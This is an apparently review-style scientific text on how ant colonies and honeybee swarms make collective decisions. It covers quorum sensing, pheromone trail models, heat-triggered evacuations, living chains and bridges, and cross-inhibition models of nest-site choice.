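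Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, found that response thresholds vary among workers of another ant, *Myrmica kotokui*, whose colonies preferred the better of two options. They argue that members need only answer "yes" or "no" to each option, because the best option gets the most yeses. This holds on average, but in a small group the worse option can still get more yeses by chance.

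### Sensing a quorum and starting to carry

An ant switches from leading tandem runs to carrying nestmates once the new nest holds a quorum. She cannot count the ants there, so she needs another cue to their number.

Pratt (2005), in *Quorum sensing by encounter rates in the ant Temnothorax albipennis*, found that an ant senses a quorum by how often she bumps into nestmates. When he prevented ants in a crowded nest from touching the others, they went on leading tandem runs as if the nest were empty, so the sight or smell of the crowd was evidently not enough. He then made the nest smaller, so that the same number of ants met more often. The ants began carrying nestmates at a lower population but at the same encounter rate as in a larger nest.

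The quorum is therefore closer to a density than to a fixed number. If the encounter rate is proportional to density, 10 ants in a nest of 750 square millimetres should have the same effect as 20 ants in a nest twice that size. A smaller nest would need fewer ants to reach the quorum, which could bias the colony towards small nests if scouts did not also judge size when inspecting a site.

Once ants start carrying, their visits to the new nest become about two minutes shorter. Pratt takes this as the time they had been spending on checking for a quorum. They no longer check, so the switch to carrying works as a commitment. Whether an ant makes that switch depends on both her own inspection of the nest and her encounters with other ants that have chosen to be there.

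Colonies can adjust the quorum. Franks, Stuttard and colleagues (2015), in *How ants use quorum sensing to estimate the average quality*, report that colonies use a lower quorum in harsh conditions than in benign ones, and that larger colonies use larger quorums. With a lower quorum, a colony gets under cover sooner but bases its choice on fewer assessments. We can estimate the resulting loss of accuracy from the earlier example, in which each newly committed scout has a 73% chance of supporting the good nest, if we leave out recruitment.

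| Quorum | Committed scouts needed | Chance that the good nest reaches the quorum first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 5 to 9 | 93% |
| 10 | 10 to 19 | 98% |

Cutting the quorum from 10 to 5 roughly halves the number of scouts needed but raises the risk of choosing the poor nest from about 2% to 7%. The smaller quorum may still be better for a colony exposed to bad weather. As the quorum grows, the benefit of enlarging it further shrinks quickly, which may be one reason ants use small quorums. In the 44 successful emigrations that Franks and colleagues observed, the quorum ranged from 4 to 18 ants.

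The calculation assumes that scouts judge the nests independently. Pradhan, Patra and Chowdhury (2021) make the same assumption in *Decentralized decision making by an ant colony*, where they calculate that if each of 100 scouts has a 57% chance of preferring the better nest, most of them will prefer it about 90% of the time. They also assume that each scout surveys both nests before choosing, but the door trial shows that this is unnecessary.

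### A nest that keeps changing

A quorum takes time to build up, so it can reflect a nest's quality over a period rather than at one moment. Franks and colleagues tested this with a nest that they could make good by covering its roof with a red filter, which made it look dark to the ants, or poor by removing the filter. The alternative nest was always bright, but its narrower entrance, which the ants prefer, made it mediocre rather than poor. In one treatment, the first nest was dark for 2.5 minutes and then bright for 7.5. The researchers repeated the same ten-minute cycle until carrying began or three hours had passed.

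Thirty colonies each went through two of three treatments. In 44 of the 60 trials, a nest reached a quorum within three hours.

| Share of time the changing nest was good | Colonies that chose it | Estimated probability of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5 of 15 | 0.33 |
| 50% | 7 of 14 | 0.48 |
| 75% | 12 of 15 | 0.81 |

Only the difference between the first and last treatments was statistically significant. Still, the choices changed in the direction expected if the colonies were responding to the nest's average quality.

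Franks and colleagues suggest that ants stay while the nest is good and drift away while it is poor, so the number inside follows a running average of the nest's quality. Recruitment contributed little, because the nests were close to the old one and trials averaged fewer than one tandem run. The number of ants inside could therefore work as a decision variable here without much positive feedback.

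Their mathematical model helps explain why the changes average out. An ant assessing a nest accepts it at a rate k per minute and abandons it at a rate ρ. The rates are k = 0.024 and ρ = 0.004 while the changing nest is good, and k = 0.016 and ρ = 0.012 while it is poor. If it is good half the time, the averages are 0.020 and 0.008, the same as the rates for the mediocre nest. The chance that an ant eventually accepts a nest is k/(k + ρ), which is 71% for both nests. The changing nest's average rates give a chance of 79% if it is good 75% of the time, and 64% if it is good 25% of the time.

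Averaging the rates works because an ant in the model typically takes between 40 minutes and four hours to accept or abandon a nest. The filter changes several times in that period, so its state at any one moment has little influence. The model gave similar results even with a 30-minute cycle. A much slower cycle could mislead a colony more, because the colony might reach its quorum during one long good period.

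The counts inside the nests fit this explanation less well than the final choices do. When the changing nest was good half the time, ants accumulated in it significantly faster than in the mediocre nest, yet colonies chose the two equally often. When it was good 75% of the time, colonies clearly favoured it, but the difference in accumulation was not significant. In the model's main runs, the simulated ants failed to reach a quorum within three hours, so the model is better at explaining how numbers build up than at explaining the final choice. Because the researchers counted ants in the nests without following individuals, the experiment cannot show whether each ant also averaged what she experienced.

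### Whether colonies are more consistent than single ants

If colonies combine many separate judgements, they may avoid errors that arise when one animal compares several options. For example, an animal may change how it ranks two options when a worse third option, called a decoy, is added. Economists regard this as irrational because the decoy should not affect which of the other two is preferable.

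Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* describes how Susan Edwards and Stephen Pratt tested 26 colonies of *T. curvispinosus*. The colonies split about equally between nest A, which had a dark interior but a wide entrance, and nest B, which had a narrow entrance but a bright interior. The researchers then added decoys, such as a nest similar to B but even brighter, which might be expected to make B look better by comparison. The decoys did not change the colonies' choices.

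The experiment did not show whether single ants would have been misled, so Sasaki and Pratt (2011) gave isolated ants and whole colonies the same choice in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*. The isolated ants changed their preference between two nests after experiencing an unattractive decoy, but the colonies did not. This suggests that a colony can do more than cancel out random mistakes. Averaging the ants' choices would preserve an error that every ant tended to make, so the colony must somehow have prevented the error or limited its effect.

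Feinerman and Korman attribute this to timing, since the colony often decides before individual ants have visited enough nests for a decoy to mislead them. Too many options cause a similar problem. In *Groups have a larger cognitive capacity than individuals*, Sasaki and Pratt (2012) compared lone ants with whole colonies choosing among two or eight nests, half of them good and half poor. Lone ants usually chose well between two nests but almost at random among eight. Colonies did equally well in both cases, because each ant assessed only a few of the nests.

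Another possible explanation is the threshold rule. If an ant judges each nest against her own standard, contrast between nests cannot mislead her, however many she visits. Researchers could test between the two explanations by placing the decoy where most scouts would enter it before any other nest. Colonies' preferences should then start to shift if they are protected only because few ants see several nests, but should stay the same if the ants judge each nest on its own.

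The colonies' advantage also has limits. With 26 colonies, an even split has a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, so a modest effect of the decoys could have gone unnoticed. A colony could also consistently prefer the worse nest, so consistent choices are not necessarily accurate. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes *Temnothorax* colonies as immune to such errors only "in some situations", and models of positive feedback predict that groups can be irrational too.

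How long a colony takes to choose is another test of its rationality. When two nests are similar, choosing the worse one does little harm, so it makes sense to decide quickly. People tend to spend longer on close choices instead. *Rational time investment during collective decision making in Temnothorax ants* reports that colonies of *T. albipennis* avoid this error. *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* notes that single ants, like people, take longer when the nests are similar.

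However, groups are not always better. In an experiment cited in the same acorn-ant study, colonies outperformed single ants at a difficult perceptual task but did worse at an easy one. Colonies may have done worse at the easy task because recruitment can amplify an early mistake that a lone ant would rarely make, or would soon correct, when the difference is obvious.

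## Experiments on quantities that colonies create and respond to

Ants change the number of ants in a new nest by visiting it, and that number guides what they do next. Colonies create other such quantities when they lay trails, react to heat or link their bodies to cross gaps. Each ant senses only what is close to her, and her response changes what her nestmates sense.

### The double bridge

Many ants leave small amounts of a scent, called a pheromone, as they walk. Nestmates turn towards the scent and add more, so a busy trail attracts still more ants. Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his colleagues studied this feedback by giving a colony of Argentine ants a bridge with two branches that led to the same food. Perna, Granovskiy and colleagues (2012) recount in *Individual rules for trail pattern formation in Argentine ants (Linepithema humile)* that similar numbers of ants took each branch at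 first, but the colony eventually settled on one.

Deneubourg's team described an ant's choice at the fork with the function

P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ],

where P(A) is the probability that she takes branch A, and A and B are the amounts of pheromone on the two branches. A larger k means that ants need more pheromone before their choices become clearly non-random. The exponent n sets how strongly they favour the better-marked branch. The table shows the probability of taking branch A when k = 20 and A has twice as much pheromone as B.

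| Pheromone on A and B | n = 1 | n = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 51% | 52% |
| 20 and 10 | 57% | 64% |
| 200 and 100 | 65% | 77% |

Branch A holds 67% of the pheromone in every row. With n = 1, the branch always attracts less than 67% of the ants, so if each ant leaves the same amount, A's share of the pheromone shrinks. With n = 2, it attracts 77% of the ants once the trails are strong, and its share grows. A small lead grows once the two branches together hold more than 2k/(n − 1) units, which is 40 in this example. So with this function, a colony can settle on one of two equal branches only if n is above 1. Double-bridge experiments with Argentine ants and black garden ants gave values of n of about 2, and an experiment with ants in a corridor gave 4.

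The function also implies that a colony needs enough traffic to form a trail. *The modelling cycle for collective animal behaviour* describes a case in which the branches lead to different food sources. As the flow of ants increases, the ants at first choose at random, then form a trail to one source, and finally use both when the food becomes crowded.

When the branches are identical, chance determines which one most ants end up using. Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989), in *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, studied branches of different lengths. Ants that happen to take the shorter branch complete their trips sooner, so pheromone builds up faster there and more ants follow. The amount of pheromone on each branch then reflects its relative length, although no ant has to measure either branch. This works only if both branches are available from the start, since an established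 trail can keep Argentine ants on a longer path.

### How single ants follow a trail

The exponents came from the way colonies divided between branches, not from tracking individual ants. Perna and colleagues filled this gap by filming 12 groups of 1,000 Argentine ants as they explored an empty arena one metre across. They recorded about 600,000 short movements. Pheromone is invisible, so they estimated how much there was at each point from the number of ants that had passed over it. They then compared the estimated amounts within a centimetre of an ant, to her front left (L) and front right (R), with the angle of her next turn. On average, ants turned left by roughly

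35° × (L − R) / (L + R).

An ant's turning follows a form of Weber's law, in which a response depends on the relative difference between two stimuli. With 600 units of pheromone on the left and 300 on the right, an ant turns about 12° to the left, as she does with 6,000 and 3,000. The response weakened when the total fell below about 50 units, probably because the ants could no longer detect the scent. Walking speed hardly depended on pheromone.

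Treated as a rule for choosing a branch, this proportional response corresponds to n = 1, which should prevent a colony from settling on one. Perna and colleagues resolved the contradiction by considering how an ant reaches the fork. Her turns also vary at random, so she drifts towards the stronger scent with a good deal of scatter. The fork then converts even a slight displacement to the left into a complete choice of the left branch. In their calculation, the probability of going left is

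½ × [1 + erf(c × (L − R) / (L + R))],

where erf is the error function, an S-shaped curve related to the normal distribution, and c compares the drift with the scatter. If the left branch has twice as much pheromone, an ant takes it 68% of the time when c = 1 and 83% of the time when c = 2. Both figures exceed the left branch's 67% share of the pheromone, so its lead can grow. At c = 0.5 the figure is only 59%, and the lead shrinks. A colony can therefore choose steeply although its members respond in proportion, provided that their movements are not too erratic.

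When the team simulated ants with this response on a double bridge, about 70% of them ended up on one branch. In an open arena, the simulated ants also formed trails, but these were more winding and had more loops than real ones, so real ants probably use other cues as well. The pheromone map is an estimate, and anything else that led ants along the same paths could have made their response to scent look stronger. The experiment shows that a colony does not need steep individual responses, but it does not rule them out. Later trail models, including *Branched flows in active random walks* (2023) and *Walk this way*, start from Weber's law.

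*Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants* reports that colonies divide more evenly between rich food sources than between poor ones. Weber's law may also explain this result. If many ants mark both branches, one more mark barely changes the ratio of marks between them.

Trail choice can also depend on features unrelated to food. *Effect of Trail Bifurcation Asymmetry and Pheromone Presence or Absence* describes tests in which black garden ants met a fork with equal pheromone on both arms. The ants divided about evenly when the fork was symmetrical. When one arm went straight ahead and the other turned 90°, 73% went straight. Positive feedback could amplify this preference into a colony-wide choice of the straighter path.

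### A heat threshold that rises with colony size

A colony that stays in an overheated nest risks harm, but leaving also has disadvantages. *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies* (Gal and Kronauer, 2022) examines this choice in the clonal raider ant, *Ooceraea biroi*. The species has no queens and its workers reproduce asexually, so the researchers could build colonies from ants of the same age and genetic line. The ants settled around their brood on a small plaster floor at 26 °C. Every two hours, the researchers raised the temperature for 15 minutes. When the heat was strong enough, the ants became restless, and within a few minutes the whole colony left in a column.

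At 33 °C, a borderline temperature, either most of the ants left or most stayed. Across 24 trials with each of three colonies, the average correlation between two ants' choices was 0.42. Something else that varied between trials, such as hunger, could also produce a correlation like this, but the direction in which the ants left is harder to explain that way. In further trials at 40 °C, the correlation between their directions was 0.63, even though the floor warmed evenly and so the heat did not favor any direction.

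Gal and Kronauer counted an evacuation when at least 90% of the colony was outside the nest for 30 seconds. In ten colonies of 36 workers, the temperature threshold for evacuation was 34.1 °C, with a 95% confidence interval of 33.3 to 34.8 °C. They then tested colonies of 10, 20, 50, 100 and 200 workers, three of each size, and larger colonies had higher thresholds. Rockefeller University's *Ant colonies behave like neural networks when making decisions* reports that colonies of 200 stayed until the temperature passed 36 °C. All these temperatures are heater settings, and the floor may have been slightly cooler or warmer.

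Two common accounts of group sensing predict something else. If a colony pooled its members' estimates of the temperature, a larger colony should respond more precisely but have the same threshold. If a single alert ant were enough to trigger an evacuation, a larger colony should evacuate at a lower temperature. For example, if each ant had a 5% chance of raising the alarm, at least one would do so 40% of the time in a colony of 10 and almost always in a colony of 200.

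The timing of the response suggested a different explanation. During the first one to three minutes of moderate heat, the number of active ants varied widely around half the colony, as if each ant were responding on her own. Over the next five to ten minutes, either nearly all the ants became active or nearly all calmed down.

Gal and Kronauer's model has the same two stages. Each ant first becomes active if the temperature exceeds her personal threshold. Active ants then excite the others, while calm ants inhibit them. If m is the active share of a colony of N ants, the net push towards activity is

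E × m − I × N × (1 − m),

where E and I are the strengths of excitation and inhibition. Only inhibition grows with N. The reasoning is that excitation may pass by touch, and in a crowded nest an ant can touch only so many neighbours however large the colony is. Inhibition may come from an airborne scent, which becomes more concentrated as more calm ants release it. The colony evacuates if the initial active share exceeds the point where the two forces balance, m = IN / (E + IN).

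The table shows the effect for E = 100 × I, if the ants' personal thresholds average 35.3 °C with a standard deviation of 1.9 °C.

| Workers | Share that must become active first | Colony's threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 32.8 °C |
| 36 | 26% | 34.1 °C |
| 200 | 67% | 36.1 °C |

These illustrative values were chosen to reproduce the reported temperatures for 36 and 200 workers, so the match is not evidence for the model. They show how colony size can affect the outcome even if no ant knows the size. A larger colony needs a larger share of its ants to be active, which takes more heat. In the model, the colony's threshold can vary only because its members' thresholds differ.

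Nobody has identified the signals. *The Alarm Pheromone and Alarm Response of the Clonal Raider Ant* reports that adding one alarmed ant to a colony's arena made others leave their nest pile, so an alarm scent could supply the excitation. That would complicate the model, because an airborne alarm should also strengthen as more ants release it. Larger colonies would then wait longer only if inhibition grew even faster with colony size. An inhibitory scent that marks the nest and does not depend on the number of calm ants could also produce a rising threshold.

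It is also unclear whether larger colonies benefit from waiting. Kronauer suggests that they may lose more by moving. The experiment could not test this, because the whole floor was equally hot and leaving the nest brought the ants no relief.

### Weaver-ant chains and unknown payoffs

Weaver ants hang from one another to form chains that reach down to new ground. An ant in a chain cannot forage or defend the colony, and the ants cannot find out what lies below until the chain is complete. In *A simple mechanism for collective decision-making in the absence of payoff information*, Carlesso, McNab and colleagues (2023) asked how a colony limits the number of ants it commits to a chain. They let ants build chains from a stick to a platform 25, 35 or 50 millimetres below and followed individuals at the tip, where 92% of joining ants attached themselves.

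Of 322 ants that arrived at the tip, 180 (56%) joined the chain. The probability of joining did not measurably depend on the chain's length, the traffic or the distance to the platform. Ants that joined stayed longer when the platform was closer or when many nestmates were arriving at the tip, and they left sooner when many were walking back up.

The size of a chain depends on how many ants join and how long they stay. At the average traffic of 0.12 ants per second, with a 56% chance that each ant joins, a chain gains about four ants a minute. It would level off at about four ants if each stayed for one minute, and at about 20 if each stayed for five. In the team's model, the rate of leaving rises exponentially with the distance to the platform, so ants leave sooner when the gap is long, and the chain stays small. As a chain grows, its tip gets closer to the platform, so ants stay longer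 and the chain grows more easily. For gaps above 89 millimetres, the model predicts that ants leave too quickly for a chain to start, even in heavy traffic.

A rival model in which distance had no effect fitted the original trials equally well, so the team tested a gap of 110 millimetres. They excluded four of the ten groups because those four also failed to build across 35 millimetres afterwards. None of the other six completed a chain in 30 minutes, but this is weak evidence against the rival model, which predicted completion after 32 minutes. The length of the chains is stronger evidence, because the longest reached only 47 millimetres before falling apart, whereas the rival model predicted a nearly complete chain.

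The team then got ants to build longer chains by lowering the platform as the chain grew, keeping it within about two centimetres of the tip. In all eight trials the chains exceeded 90 millimetres, and the longest reached 125. The experiment is not perfectly matched with the 110-millimetre test, because it used groups of 500 ants instead of 200 and had more traffic, but it shows that long chains are physically possible. Poor eyesight also seems an unlikely reason for the failures at 110 millimetres, because five of the six groups began chains there, and weaver ants do not seem to start one unless they can see something to reach.

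The colony can judge from the distance roughly how many more ants a chain will need, but not whether there is food below. The ants built the longest chains towards a platform that had none. The moving platform also shows that the ants respond to the remaining distance and not to how many ants are already in the chain. Carlesso and colleagues compare the behaviour to a gambler's budget, but a gambler with a fixed budget would eventually stop, while the ants kept building past their usual limit because the goal always looked close. In nature the ground rarely moves away, so the distance at the start is a good guide to the total number of ants needed.

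Limiting the effort put into chains in this way makes sense if what lies below long gaps is, on average, about as valuable as what lies below short ones. But a colony following this rule would miss a rich food source just beyond its reach, and could build a short chain to bare ground.

### Army-ant bridges

Army ants of the genus *Eciton* also build with their bodies, but they must keep a bridge working while thousands of nestmates run across it. Garnier, Murphy and colleagues (2013), in *Stability and Responsiveness in a Self-Organized Living Architecture*, removed the ants from natural bridges with tweezers and filmed them rebuilding. Traffic returned to normal within about 30 seconds, when the new bridges had only 43% as many ants as the originals. A bridge therefore usually contains more ants than it needs to carry its traffic.

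The researchers followed 50 ants. The more nestmates walked over an ant, and the more neighbours she was attached to, the longer she stayed in the bridge. Total traffic across the gap had no detectable effect on how long ants stayed, which suggests that each ant responds to what she feels on her own body. This creates positive feedback, because a bridge lets traffic through and the traffic keeps the bridge in place. When traffic stops, the ants lose the contact that kept them there. The researchers' simulated bridges withstood the regular fluctuations of a busy trail, which typically repeat every 3.4 seconds, but responded quickly to a sudden interruption. Real bridges also responded quickly when the researchers swept ants off the trail.

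A similar rule may operate in Old World army ants, a separate lineage. Mizumoto, Arimoto and colleagues (2026, *Independent evolution of a living bridge*) cut a twig that the ants were crossing in Borneo. The ants bridged the 5-millimetre gap three times, and one of the two collapses coincided with a fall in traffic. This was a single observation of one colony.

Army ant bridges often hang between leaves and twigs that move. To test how the bridges respond to movement, McCreery, Gemayel and colleagues (2022), in *Hysteresis stabilizes dynamic control of self-assembled army ant constructions*, led foraging trails in Panama over an adjustable gap. They widened the gap by one millimetre every 30 seconds until it reached 30 millimetres, then narrowed it at the same rate. In all ten trials, the bridge contained more ants at a given width while the gap was narrowing than while it was widening.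 This dependence on the past is called hysteresis. The researchers measured it as the area between the widening and narrowing curves divided by the area under the higher one, and found an average of 0.28.

They explained the pattern with an "accumulator" model. In the model, ants join and leave at equal rates when there are about 0.51 ants per millimetre of gap, or about ten ants for a 20-millimetre gap. With five ants too few, the expected number joining in each half-minute is about 28% higher than at balance, and the number leaving is about 28% lower. With ten too many, joining falls by 39% and leaving nearly doubles. If a breeze widens the gap by one millimetre, the bridge is only half an ant short, and both rates change by less than 4%. A single small shift therefore has little effect, but repeated shifts in the same direction build up a shortage that the ants correct.

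McCreery and colleagues compared this model with two others in which the chances of joining and leaving depended only on whether the gap was widening or narrowing. They also simulated a gap that shifted back and forth between 29 and 30 millimetres.

| | Average hysteresis | Shifting gap: bridges that stayed between 5 and 25 ants | Shifting gap: bridges that fell to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chances | −0.22 | 16% | 41% |
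| Fixed chances, delayed leaving | −0.15 | 15% | 39% |
| Accumulator | 0.48 | 75% | 1% |
| Real bridges | 0.28 | Not tested | Not tested |

The accumulator model does best, though it overestimates the hysteresis. The evidence that hysteresis steadies a bridge is indirect, because the researchers did not shake real bridges. In the model, hysteresis and stability both arise because ants respond weakly to small changes and more strongly to large ones. An experiment could help show what kind of memory a bridge has by widening one gap to 20 millimetres, narrowing another to the same width, and then holding both still. The model predicts that both bridges would slowly approach ten ants. If the number of ants remained different, the structure would have a more lasting memory than the model predicts.

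What the ants sense is less certain. McCreery and colleagues expected ants to join a bridge that was hard to cross, but they tended to join after traffic had been flowing unusually well. The researchers proposed that ants leave when they feel less stretched, which happens when a bridge has too many members and becomes slack. They could not measure the tension on individual ants, and the slackness of the whole bridge did not predict departures. Garnier and colleagues found that ants leave when fewer nestmates walk over them, which fits the idea because less traffic also means less load.

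Part of the increase in leaving may not require a stretch cue. If every ant has the same chance of leaving, a bridge with 20 ants will lose twice as many as a bridge with ten, which is close to the increase in the accumulator model. This would also help to reconcile the model with Garnier and colleagues' finding that ants stay longer in denser bridges. The models with fixed chances did not include this correction for the number of ants, so their failure does not show that ants sense an excess.

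### Which of these are emergent decision variables

Many ants produce each of these quantities, and the table shows how far each one meets the other conditions for an emergent decision variable.

| Quantity | Information about the options | Cause of the outcome | Beyond any one member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pheromone on two branches | Yes, if path lengths or food differ | Yes | Yes |
| Share of ants active in the heat | Yes, about temperature | Likely | Yes |
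| Distance from chain tip to ground | About cost only | Yes | Doubtful |
| Ants per millimetre of bridge | About the gap and traffic, but there are no rival options | Partly | Yes |

Of the quantities that colonies create and respond to, pheromone trails are the most similar to the scout counts of a bee swarm because each option has its own amount, although a trail can remain after the conditions that produced it have changed. On a bridge with identical branches, pheromone still determines which branch the ants choose, but it breaks the symmetry between the branches without indicating any difference in quality. If one branch were shorter, the same ants could use pheromone to make an informed choice.

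In the heat experiments, the decision variable would be the share of active ants rather than the threshold temperature, which is only the temperature at which that share tends to make the colony leave. The researchers varied the temperature and the number of ants, but not the active share on its own. A direct test would be to warm some ants separately and return them to a colony held just below its threshold. If the model is right, returning enough warmed ants should trigger an evacuation without any further rise in temperature.

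The chain offers the best causal evidence, because lowering the platform changed the distance directly and the colony built further. But an ant at the tip can apparently see the whole distance, though not how many ants are in the chain or how many the colony can spare. A single ant can therefore respond to the cue, even though the limit on the colony's investment emerges from many ants' separate stays in the chain.

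The experiments gave the ants one crossing and measured how they maintained it, so the bridge's density is better understood as something the colony regulates, as a thermostat regulates temperature, than as part of a decision. Density could become part of a decision if a trail split between two gaps. Ants join bridges where traffic flows well, so the easier crossing might gain builders faster until the other bridge fell apart.

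## Mathematical models of recruitment and inhibition

The number of scouts supporting a nest site is another quantity that a group creates and responds to. Equations for how this number changes can show when a swarm should settle on one of two sites and when it should stay split between them.

### The two-site model

Seeley, Visscher and colleagues (2012) developed such equations alongside their stop-signal experiments, and Pais, Hogan and colleagues (2013), in *A Mechanism for Value-Sensitive Decision-Making*, analysed them in detail. Let A and B be the fractions of scouts committed to each site, and U = 1 − A − B the uncommitted fraction. For two equally good sites,

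dA/dt = γU − αA + ρAU − σAB

dB/dt = γU − αB + ρBU − σAB.

The table describes each term and gives its value for a swarm with 30% of its scouts at A, 20% at B and 50% uncommitted, when γ = ρ = 2, α = 0.5 and σ = 2. The time unit is arbitrary, so only the relative sizes of the rates matter.

| Event | Term for A | Change in A | Change in B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted scouts discover the site on their own | γU | +1.00 | +1.00 |
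| Supporters abandon the site without any signal | −αA | −0.15 | −0.10 |
| Supporters recruit uncommitted scouts | ρAU | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| Supporters of the rival site stop them | −σAB | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Total | | +1.03 | +0.98 |

Recruitment depends on the product of A and U because a supporter has to meet an uncommitted scout. Cross-inhibition depends on the product of A and B because supporters of rival sites have to meet. A scout stopped by cross-inhibition becomes uncommitted and can follow another dance.

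Discovery and cross-inhibition change both sites by the same amount, so they disappear when we subtract the second equation from the first:

d(A − B)/dt = (ρU − α)(A − B).

A lead therefore grows if U is greater than α/ρ and shrinks if U is smaller. The stop signal affects the lead only indirectly, by returning scouts to the uncommitted pool, where the site with more recruiters recruits more of them.

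### Why only targeted stopping breaks a tie

In a tie, A and B are equal and each site gains scouts as fast as it loses them. Setting dA/dt to zero and dividing by A gives

ρU − α = σA − γU/A.

The left side is the growth rate of a small lead. The tie is therefore unstable if σA² > γU, that is, if stop signals remove scouts from each site faster than scouts discover it independently. Discovery preserves a tie because it sends equal numbers of scouts to both sites, whichever is ahead, and uses up scouts who might otherwise have been recruited to the leading site.

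Seeley and colleagues compared three models. In the first, which theorists had proposed as a route to statistically optimal decisions, scouts persuade rivals to switch directly to their own site. In the second, scouts deliver stop signals to any dancer they meet. In the third, scouts stop only dancers for the rival site, which is close to what the researchers had observed. The same calculation gives the growth rate of a small lead for each model.

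| Form of inhibition | Growth rate of a small lead |
|---|---|
| Direct switching, when rivals meet | −γU/A |
| Stopping any dancer | −γU/A |
| Stopping rivals only | σA − γU/A |

Only the last can be positive. With direct switching, equal sites exchange equal numbers of scouts, and no scouts return to the uncommitted pool. Seeley and colleagues describe a stronger pull towards a tie in their version, because more scouts switch away from a site once it has the majority. They found that any spontaneous loss of supporters, however slight, made the deadlock stable. Stopping dancers for any site returns scouts to the uncommitted pool, but the leading site loses more of them because its supporters often stop one another.

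### The threshold for equal sites

The point at which a tie becomes unstable follows from the two conditions already given. A lead neither grows nor shrinks when U = α/ρ. The remaining scouts divide equally, so A = (1 − α/ρ)/2. Substituting both values into σA² = γU gives the critical rate of cross-inhibition:

σ* = 4αγρ/(ρ − α)².

Pais and colleagues link the rates to the value v of a site. Scouts discover and recruit to better sites faster, so γ = ρ = v, and they abandon them more slowly, so α = 1/v. The tie then becomes unstable when U reaches 1/v², and the formula simplifies to

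σ* = 4v³/(v² − 1)².

The formula gives 4 × 8/3² = 32/9, or about 3.56, for two mediocre sites with v = 2, and 4 × 125/24² = 500/576, or about 0.87, for two good sites with v = 5. It applies only if v is greater than 1. When v is 1 or less, scouts abandon a site at least as fast as they could recruit to it even if the whole swarm were uncommitted, so a lead cannot grow at any rate of stopping.

Mathematicians call the change at σ* a pitchfork bifurcation. Below the threshold, the swarm has one stable state, the even split. Above it, the even split still balances but is unstable, like a ball on top of a hill, and a stable state appears on each side of it. On a graph of the lead against σ, one line divides into three prongs, which give the bifurcation its name. The swarm follows one of the two outer prongs at random.

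### Holding out between poor sites

A swarm with a fixed rate of cross-inhibition treats poor and good pairs of sites differently. The table gives solutions to the equations for σ = 2, which lies between the two thresholds.

| | Two sites with v = 2 | Two sites with v = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncommitted share needed for a lead to grow | 25% | 4% |
| Uncommitted share in a tie | 19% | 7% |
| Growth rate of a small lead | −0.12 | +0.16 |
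| Final support for the two sites | 41% and 41% | 84% and 12% |

The difference arises because scouts support good sites for longer and recruit more strongly for them, so the leading site can extend its lead even when few scouts are uncommitted. When both sites are poor, scouts abandon the leading site faster than its supporters can recruit replacements. More scouts also remain uncommitted and free to search for a better site.

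In a simulation by Pais and colleagues, two poor sites remained deadlocked until a third, better one appeared at time 30 and won. This behaviour would be useful to a real swarm, but waiting uses up the honey the bees carried from the old hive. Pais and colleagues suggest that a swarm could gradually increase its stop signalling, so that it eventually accepts a site it had not accepted earlier. When they raised σ steadily from 0 to 3 for two sites with v = 3, the tie broke after σ passed the predicted threshold of about 1.7.

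A site can win a tie and still fall short of a quorum. After the tie breaks, the equations settle at U = 1/v² and AB = 1/(vσ), so the losing site keeps some support as long as scouts go on discovering it. For v = 5 and σ = 1, the split is 65% to 31%. If the quorum is 70% of all scouts, as in many of Pais and colleagues' plots, σ must be at least 1.10 for the winner to reach it when v = 5, compared with 0.87 to break the tie. When v = 2, σ must be at least 14.3, compared with 3.56. A high quorum therefore makes a swarm much more reluctant to accept mediocre sites than you would expect from the bifurcation alone.

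A tie between two sites cannot keep the swarm waiting if the quorum is low enough for both sites to reach, as it was in the island trials.

Pais and colleagues infer that the swarms that chose one large box over four mediocre ones must have been in a deadlock between the mediocre boxes until they found the large one. The trials are weak evidence for this, because slow recruitment to mediocre boxes could also explain the late choices, as it does in an earlier model without a stop signal. A better test would be to leave swarms with two equally poor boxes for longer than they normally take to decide. A deadlock should keep support for both boxes steady, whereas slow recruitment should eventually bring one of them to a quorum.

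### How much the threshold depends on the assumptions

The threshold values depend on the assumption that discovery is as strong as recruitment (γ = ρ). This probably overstates discovery in a swarm, where many scouts learn of a site from dances. Since σ* is proportional to γ, reducing discovery to a tenth reduces the threshold to a tenth, from 3.56 to 0.36 for v = 2. A swarm in which independent discovery is rare would break ties with very little stop signalling, and would remain undecided only when the sites were very poor.

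The threshold is also sensitive to signals from a dancer's own side. If scouts stop supporters of their own site at a rate s, the growth rate of a small lead becomes

(σ − s)A − γU/A.

In the 2012 experiments, there was about one such signal for every nine from rivals before the choice. With s = σ/9, the threshold for v = 5 rises from 0.87 to about 2.4. For v = 2 there is no threshold, and the tie remains stable however strong the stop signalling is. The effect is smaller if discovery is weaker. With γ at a fifth of ρ, the threshold for v = 2 rises only from 0.71 to 1.04.

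If scouts give stop signals to dancers for their own site as often as the unpublished trials with unequal nest boxes suggest, stop signals could do little or nothing to break ties in some swarms. Measuring how often uncommitted scouts find a site without following a dance would therefore be as useful for testing the model as counting stop signals.

### When one site is better

Sites usually differ in value. When they do, each has its own rates of discovery, recruitment and abandonment, but Pais and colleagues keep σ the same for both. If one site has a value of 4.25 and the other 3.75, the equations have only one stable state at σ = 3, with 89% of the scouts supporting the better site. At σ = 6, they have two stable states, one with 92% of the scouts supporting the better site and the other with 83% supporting the worse site.

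As cross-inhibition gets stronger, it first sharpens the choice and then makes it possible for the swarm to get stuck on the worse site. At σ = 6, the boundary between the two outcomes passes through the point where about 56% of scouts are committed to the worse site and 26% to the better one. A swarm that starts with no committed scouts would usually avoid the region that leads to the worse site, but it might enter that region if it found the worse site much earlier than the better one.

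The danger disappears when the sites differ more in value. With sites valued at 4.5 and 3.5 and σ = 6, for example, the model again has only one stable outcome. Pais and colleagues found that the smallest difference that guarantees a single stable outcome grows roughly in proportion to the sites' average value, at least when that average is high. This resembles Weber's law, which also described how Argentine ants respond to scent. Stronger cross-inhibition makes the required difference larger, so the swarm treats more pairs of sites as practically equal.

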